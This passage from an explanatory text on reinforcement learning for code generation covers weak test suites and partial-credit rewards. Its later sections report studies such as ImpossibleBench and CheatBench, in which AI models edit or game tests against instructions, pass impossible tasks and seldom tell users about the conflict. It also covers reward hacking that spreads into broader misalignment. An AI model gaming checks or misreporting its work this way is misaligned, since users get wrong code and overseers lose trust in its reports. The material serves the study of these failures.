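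The opposite answer extends Yue et al.'s argument. If the base model can perform each step, it already gives the whole combination some small probability, and RL only raises that probability. On this view, the base model should catch up with enough attempts, its accuracy on single steps should predict what RL can achieve, and RL should fail when no attempt produces a complete solution. Wang and colleagues' correlations support the second prediction, and Qu's two failed models support the third.

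Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts to allow. Gemma's progress looks like a new ability if the base model gets 64 attempts at each test problem, but the six solved problems in the training logs make it look like amplification. For HAS, giving the untrained Qwen model a million attempts would settle the question. If it succeeded 50 times, RL would have amplified a rare existing ability. If it never succeeded, the claim that the ability was already there would have little practical meaning.

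The first answer suits comparisons with human programmers, who get credit for combining textbook techniques. The second is better for predicting where RL will fail, because it focuses on the steps a model lacks. Qu's models that had learned only F solved no problems before or after RL.

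## Programs that pass the tests without being correct

Experiments usually count a problem as solved when a program passes a set of tests. The tests cover a finite number of inputs, so a program can be right on all of them and wrong on others. For example, if a test suite for Backspace contains only pairs of strings for which the answer is YES, a program that always prints YES without reading its input will pass every test.

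RL makes such a program more common if the model ever writes it. Suppose that 92% of a model's programs fail this suite, 6% always print YES and 2% are correct. Both passing programs have the same advantage, 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, so the gradients for their logits are 0.06 × 0.92 ≈ 0.055 for the always-YES program and 0.02 × 0.92 ≈ 0.018 for the correct one. The always-YES program therefore becomes more common relative to the correct one as well as to the failures. If training continues in small steps until 95% of the programs pass, only about 3% are correct. A KL penalty would help somewhat, because the optimum under the penalty keeps the two passing programs in their original ratio of three to one, so about 24% would be correct at the same pass rate.

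A single test with the answer NO would catch this program. More subtle mistakes need more specific tests, and a model makes millions of attempts during training, so it may produce an incorrect program that passes them all.

### How often an accepted program is wrong

While building AlphaCode, Li and colleagues measured this problem by checking accepted programs by hand. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem. They give no figure for slow programs on HumanEval because most of its problems have no time limit.

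| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

The original CodeContests tests were weak partly because Codeforces does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. Li and colleagues made new tests by changing existing inputs slightly, for example by swapping letters or adding one to a number. They kept a new test only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output. They also removed validation and test problems whose tests all had the same expected output, which rules out the always-YES program. However, a small change to a short input gives another short input, and the slow program for Backspace would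 pass any number of such tests. This may be why so many slow programs still passed.

The model wrote 10,000 programs for each APPS problem and a million for each CodeContests problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. The audit's rates are therefore little guide to the error in a pass@1 score. They are more relevant to pass@k with a large k, and to RL, which also samples many programs. CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF all used APPS, so their checkers probably rewarded some wrong programs. AlphaCode's Codeforces rankings are not affected, because Codeforces judged those programs with its own tests.

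### Tests aimed at known mistakes

Tests can also reject correct programs. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, cites evidence that many CodeContests tests break the rules of their problems, so correct solutions fail. CodeContests+, a revised version of the dataset, addresses this with an input generator and a validator for each problem, much like those in the o1-ioi procedure.

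*AetherCode* uses the same method for 456 problems from the olympiads and university contests, and people check each validator. It treats the test suite as a classifier and measures the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail. For this, the benchmark's developers collected more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 wrong ones for each problem. The automatic tests let some wrong programs through, so 67 experienced contestants wrote more tests to catch them. Reviewers with at least three ICPC gold medals each then checked the tests for every problem.

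The final tests accept all the correct programs and reject all the wrong ones. But the experts wrote tests to defeat these wrong programs, so rejecting them all does not mean the tests would catch new mistakes. Even if the 20 wrong programs for a problem were a fresh random sample, rejecting all of them would be consistent with the tests accepting up to 14% of such programs. The collected programs also came from people, and a model may make mistakes that people do not.

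In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find such mistakes. The model reads a problem and two candidate programs, runs them, and writes a generator for an input on which their outputs differ. It does not need to know the correct output, because if the problem has only one right answer for that input, different outputs prove that at least one program is wrong.

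Ma and colleagues first trained the verifier to imitate about 60,000 successful searches by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a valid input that separates the two programs, 0 for a valid input that doesn't, and −1 for an invalid input. At answer time, another model writes 64 programs for a problem, and the verifier produces 512 inputs. On each input, each program that gives the most common output gets one vote, and the system submits the program with the most votes. The table compares this method with choosing a program at random and with voting on inputs from ordinary random generators, using programs written by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

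| Benchmark | Random choice | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the verifier's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (US olympiad) | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Recent Codeforces contests | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The verifier also found a false positive in a benchmark. The task was to remove neighbouring pairs from a list of numbers so that the differences within the pairs add up to as much as possible. The benchmark had accepted two programs, but for the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96 one printed 159 and the other 167. The best possible total is 159, and the program that printed 167 had paired numbers that were never neighbours. Ma and colleagues give only this example, so it is unclear how common such errors are. Like o3's brute-force check, the method misses any mistake that both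 programs share.

### When partial credit misleads

The choice of reward also affects which wrong programs a model learns to write. A pass-or-fail reward reinforces only programs that pass the whole suite. A reward equal to the share of tests passed also reinforces programs known to be wrong, in the hope that they lead to correct ones.

A program that scores higher on the tests may not be closer to correct. Suppose Backspace has eight tests with short strings and two with long ones. The slow program passes only the short ones and scores 0.8. Another program compares the strings from their last letters, as the correct one does, but moves back one letter instead of two when the letters differ. Changing one character would fix it, but it might pass only five tests and score 0.5. If a GRPO group contains only these two programs, in equal numbers, training makes the slow program more likely and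 the nearly correct one less likely.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* measures how often programs with a flawed approach score better than nearly correct ones. The researchers examined 392 problems for which none of a model's 16 attempts passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 compared the failed programs with a correct one and sorted them into near misses, which needed small repairs, and dead ends, which used the wrong method or were too slow. For 318 problems the attempts included both kinds, and in 36.5% of these the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one. The updates largely cancelled out, so a training step on such a group hardly changed the probability of the correct program.

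The table compares scores after training with each of the two rewards. Each score is an average over two sets of problems. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Starting model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass or fail | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, pass or fail | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
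| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score. It also lowered pass@16 by about two points every time. Neither giving more weight to difficult tests nor switching from partial credit to pass or fail a third of the way through training helped, although the switch had been decisive for DELTA's puzzles. In those puzzles, the base model never wrote a complete solution, and programs that handled more tapes were usually closer to being complete. In ordinary programming problems, a model often has some chance of passing, and a higher score may only mean that a program handles the easy cases.

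In their work on repeated checking, Fu and colleagues used a squared reward that depends on the order of the tests. A program that passes k of T tests before its first failure earns (k/T)². With ten tests, a program that first fails on the ninth earns 0.64, and one that first fails on the fourth earns 0.09. Passing nine tests instead of eight before failing adds 0.17, whereas passing two instead of one adds only 0.03. Fu and colleagues designed the reward this way to make targeting the first few tests less worthwhile.

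Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 55.2% of 175 LiveCodeBench problems with one attempt before training, 55.4% after training with a pass-or-fail reward, 59.9% with a linear reward and 61.6% with the squared one. The pass-or-fail reward had almost no effect, perhaps because the training problems were too hard for the model. If so, partial credit had more room to help. The two studies also used different training data, since many of Fu and colleagues' tasks required the model to repair its own programs.

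In the Backspace example, squaring changes the size of the rewards but not their order, so the slow program still gets a higher reward than the nearly correct one.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

When a program passes ordinary tests, someone still has to read it to find out whether it is correct. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass them. They told the models to follow the task description if it conflicted with the tests, so a pass shows that a model followed the tests against its instructions. They call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate, which would ideally be zero.

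ImpossibleBench alters tasks from LiveCodeBench, where a program is usually a single file, and from SWE-bench, where the software has many files. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test. For Backspace, the altered test might require YES for "ababa" and "bb", although the correct answer is NO. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other.

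Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues confirmed that both the original human fix and the unchanged software failed the tests, and they discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for checking the LiveCodeBench tasks. The models could read and edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited editing. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests.

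On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. More capable models generally passed more of these tasks, but the two newer Claude models passed fewer than Sonnet 3.7. On the conflicting tasks, where the contradiction is easier to see, GPT-5 still passed 54%. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models passed the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions, all of which prohibited changing the tests. Under the loosest, the models were to write a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, and GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks. Under the strictest, they were to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to write code just to pass it. With this version, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, and o3's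 fell from over 85% to 33%. None of the versions significantly changed the models' scores on the original tasks.

The loosest version gave the model two conflicting orders, so a pass under it is weak evidence of misconduct. But the next version had no instruction to pass the tests, and the pass rates for GPT-5 and o3 were still above 85%. Strict instructions helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks with them and 66% with looser ones.

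Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests and the number of submissions allowed. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks. RLEF used hidden tests for a similar reason. Letting models read the tests but not change them lowered the original-task scores less, though some models still cheated. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

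The most useful change for OpenAI's models was letting them hand a faulty task back to a person. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks then fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The models may therefore have passed some of these tasks because they had no accepted way to stop.

Language models monitoring the attempts caught 86–89% of the improper passes on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Ordinary software work has no deliberately impossible tests to show which passes are improper, so many could go unnoticed.

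### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still do this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks. In a separate part of the study, the same model never approved of a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. Across the models and conditions, a model's answers about what it would do were only weakly related to what it did, though the study tested few models and used different tasks for the two measurements. Putting the models under pressure increased the odds of cheating by about 76%, with a wide margin of error. The model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of 264 cheating episodes.

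The 27% is relevant to a criticism of impossible tasks that Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make in *CheatBench*. They argue that a model may take an obvious contradiction as a sign that the assignment is broken, repair the test and say so. ImpossibleBench would count this as cheating, even though the model would not have misled the user. In most of the 264 episodes, however, the model did not give the user a clear explanation.

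*CheatBench* uses tasks that appear possible, and the context makes clear that the model should do its own work. It also leaves clues to material that would make the task easier, such as another candidate's answer, and records whether the model tries to use that material. Most of its ten categories don't involve programming. In the software category, a model cheats if it looks for the existing fix to a problem it was asked to solve. The table gives results for seven of the nine models tested.

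| Model | Software category | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks but had one of the highest average cheating scores overall, so good behaviour in one kind of task does not guarantee it in others. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the prompt often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score means only that a model did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

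*ImpossibleBench* and *CheatBench* test finished models whose training is mostly secret, so their results cannot show how much of the behaviour came from rewards for passing tests or from any other part of the training.

### Effects of rewarding improper passes

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of such rewards by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with RL on programming tasks whose checkers could be exploited. Its cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The model had not trained on those tasks, so it had learned a general habit and not just answers to particular tests.

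Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether earlier training in good behaviour would prevent this. They had trained other copies of the model to follow a written constitution, which included honesty and a rule against gaming evaluations. This character training used documents about the rules, examples of answers that followed them, and RL in which another model judged whether answers complied. The character-trained models still learned to exploit programming tests. The researchers then kept rewarding the models for following the constitution during the later training, using about a quarter of each step for this, but it did not reduce the cheating either. This may be because the constitution tasks were single questions, while the exploitable tasks involved many steps of programming.

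Some effects of the character training did last. After the same RL, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of short writing tasks with exploitable scoring rules. But on the SWE-bench tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of their improper passes, apparently because these models exploited tasks where such passes are harder to spot.

Outside programming, the harm was limited. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in a simulated workplace. One of the character-trained models also lied more often on an honesty test, but RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks had a similar effect, so exploiting tests may not have been the cause. The rate of severe misbehaviour in unrelated conversations stayed close to zero.

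*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, reported that a model that had learned to exploit its programming tasks became misaligned in other ways too. "Reward hacking" means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. "Emergent misalignment" means that training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

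Khursheed and colleagues therefore confirm that rewarded exploits spread to new programming tasks, but not that they always cause serious harm elsewhere. They used one fairly small model and trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also made every programming task exploitable, which is unlikely in commercial training. Any of these choices could affect how far the behaviour spreads.

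### Copied bugs and exploited tests

Imitation instead teaches the model to copy people's mistakes about as often as people make them, as in the original Backspace example. But it doesn't reward exploiting a test, because it makes programs more likely if people wrote them, whether or not they pass. An always-YES program would be rare in the data, so it would stay rare in the model's output. Test-writers are also most familiar with human mistakes. *AetherCode*'s experts wrote their tests against wrong human programs, so those tests will often catch a model that copies human mistakes, whereas RL tends to preserve whatever mistakes the tests miss.

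The difference is smaller when developers use tests to choose the examples for imitation. Suppose they collect 1,000 human programs, of which 300 are correct, and the tests accept all 300 and 10% of the other 700. The filtered data then contain 370 programs, of which 70, or 19%, are wrong. A model trained once on these data would produce wrong programs at that rate. If the developers then sample new programs from the model, filter them with the same tests and train again, wrong programs that pass can become more common with each round, as in RL. Distillation can also pass on this fault, since a student that imitates a teacher's accepted programs learns from the wrong ones too.

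Selection at answer time can also let wrong programs through, but it does not make them more likely on the next problem.

### Proofs in place of tests

In formal verification, a developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input, not just the tested ones. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests gave the same guarantee for sorting three numbers, but a contest problem has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

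The specification may still be wrong. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Specifications also commonly omit speed. A specification of Backspace could require the program to print YES exactly when some pattern of letters and Backspaces produces t. The slow program meets this requirement, so the specification would also have to limit the number of steps.

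*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows how RL can exploit such omissions. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The tasks were APPS problems whose descriptions had been turned into formal specifications. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, including some credit for programs that compiled but could not be proved correct.

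Tan read a sample of the programs and found that many were very short. In one task, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program could be proved correct without solving the problem. Other specifications already contained the answer. The proof checker worked correctly in these cases, because the programs did satisfy their specifications.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a broader collection of 2,334 tasks for how closely the specification matched the description, how much of the answer it gave away and how hard the task was. On the 1,149 tasks that passed this filter, the same kind of training raised the average reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but the reward fell to 0.097 by the end. A larger model that could read the proof checker's error messages and try up to four times did better. The share of unseen tasks for which it produced a verified program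 rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

Writing good specifications takes expert work. Tan notes that for one project in advanced mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of a key theorem into the proof language Lean. Proofs also take a lot of work and are often three to ten times as long as the program. Tan uses a language model to rate the specifications, which takes much less work, but the ratings are not proven correct. A specification that the model wrongly approves becomes part of the reward, and RL can exploit it as it would a weak test.
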